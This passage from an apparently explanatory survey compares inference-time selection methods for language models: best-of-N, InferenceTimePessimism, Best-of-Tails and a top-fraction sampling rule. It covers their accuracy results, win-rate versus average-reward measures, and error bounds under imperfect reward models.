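Huang and colleagues also compared the new algorithm with best-of-N at N = 8,192 in the Phi-3-Mini experiments described earlier. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw. MMLU here means multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry.

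| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

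Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only the difference for OASST on GSM8K is clearly larger than the margins of error. There, pessimism raised accuracy from below that of a single draw to roughly the same level, so its main benefit was avoiding harm from a poor reward model.

The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed N at a very large value. According to Yu, Wu and Block, the algorithm struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of language model and reward model. They consider it too conservative, because it applies the same penalty to every departure from typical answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. Block also co-wrote the paper that introduced the algorithm.

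### Adapting caution to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt. They recommend pursuing high scores aggressively when such scores are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom select the few outstanding answers. They recommend caution when many answers score near the maximum, because aggressive selection then adds little quality and exposes the search to errors in the score.

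Best-of-Tails calls the second case heavy-tailed. Here the term describes the scores themselves, whereas earlier it described the errors in them. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a larger κ means that more of them are close to 1. Best-of-Tails assumes that the share of answers scoring within a distance d of the maximum is d^(1/κ). With κ = 5, 63% of answers score above 0.9, compared with 10% when κ = 1 and 0.01% when κ = 0.25.

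For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Estimate κ from roughly the top √N scores, using a standard statistical tool called the Hill estimator.
3. Convert the estimate into a number α between 1 and 2 by the formula α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts.
4. Give each answer a weight of (1 + (α − 1) × score/T)^(1/(α − 1)), and choose one at random in proportion to the weights.

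T is a temperature, and lower values favour high scores more strongly. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-N. At α = 2, they rise linearly with the score. The table applies the rule to the four scores used above, with T = 0.1.

| α | Chance of selecting 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.979 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
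| 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with budgets up to N = 1,024. They also tested it on general chat requests, using another reward model as the judge. They report that as N grew, the true reward from best-of-N and soft best-of-N often rose and then fell, while the reward from their pessimistic baseline levelled off early. Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher true reward than the pessimistic baseline and avoided the later decline, though in some cases it only matched one of the simpler methods.

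The pessimistic baseline is meant to be InferenceTimePessimism, but the formula Hsu and colleagues give for it, which corresponds to the last row of the table, lacks the cut-off λ. This formula would select the top answer only 45% of the time even at the lowest temperature, while the original algorithm always selects it when β is 0.1 or less. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they made pessimism look more conservative than it has to be.

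The shape of the score distribution does not show whether the highest scores are right, a deeper problem that the survey by Gui and colleagues illustrated. If one reward model gives its top scores to the best answers and a second gives the same scores to the worst, Best-of-Tails treats the two models identically, although the first calls for more search and the second for none.

Hsu and colleagues also note that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and can go wrong when the scores form several clusters, and that the method adds settings developers have to check.

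### Average reward or win rate

The case for replacing best-of-N with something more cautious also depends on the measure of success. Huang and colleagues used the average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate, which is the chance that the selected answer beats a random answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. They argue that this suits chat and creative writing, where people usually judge by comparing two replies and nobody observes a numerical true reward.

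The two measures can rank the same methods differently. Suppose that nearly all of the reference model's answers have a true reward of 0.5. One method returns an answer worth 0.52 in 90% of cases and a worthless one in the other 10%, while another always returns an ordinary answer worth 0.5.

| Method | Average true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.468 | 90% |
| Cautious | 0.500 | 50% |

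The win rate measures how often an answer is better but not by how much, so a terrible answer counts the same as a slightly worse one. For medical advice, where one terrible answer can outweigh many small improvements, the average reward is more informative. The win rate is more suitable for judging which of two harmless replies a user would prefer.

If every answer is simply right or wrong, the two measures agree. Let p be the accuracy of a single draw and a the accuracy after selection. A right answer beats a wrong one and ties with another right one, so it wins with probability 1 − p/2. A wrong answer can only tie with another wrong one, which gives (1 − p)/2. Weighting these by a and 1 − a gives

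win rate = (1 + a − p)/2

The win rate rises in direct proportion to accuracy, so the best method by one measure is also the best by the other.

Sriraman and Block measure the quality of a reward model by its pairwise error ε, which is roughly the share of pairs of typical answers that it ranks wrongly. Unlike the mean squared error, ε depends only on the order of the scores, as best-of-N does. They prove that the loss in win rate under best-of-N is at most a constant multiple of

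N ε log(1/ε) + a term for poor coverage

The first part grows with N, so best-of-N can still over-optimise. But with the best choice of N, its worst-case guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method that draws and scores answers can achieve. For average reward, Huang and colleagues had shown that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible guarantee even at its best N.

The difference comes from rare answers with extreme rewards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 1 and all the others are worth between 0.1 and 0.2. A search that misses the best answer loses most of the possible average reward. Its win rate falls very little, because an ordinary answer near the top of the range beats about 95% of the others. The hard cases behind the results on average reward rely on such rare answers, so they do not carry over to win rate.

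"Optimal" refers to worst-case guarantees, which can be weak. If a reward model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly and the unknown constant is 1, the first part of the bound exceeds 1 from N = 4 onwards, making the bound uninformative. Best-of-N often does far better in practice, but this theorem does not explain those cases.

To prevent the decline at large N, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top-scored fraction 1/M of the candidates. This is the same rule as the sampled version of a quantilizer, though they reach it by a different argument. The error term in the rule's guarantee is Mε instead of Nε log(1/ε), so a developer can draw more answers without increasing the risk from errors in the score. They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, loses many times as much win rate as this simpler rule. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain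 more common where developers do not need steady performance at large N, because the new rule requires tuning M.
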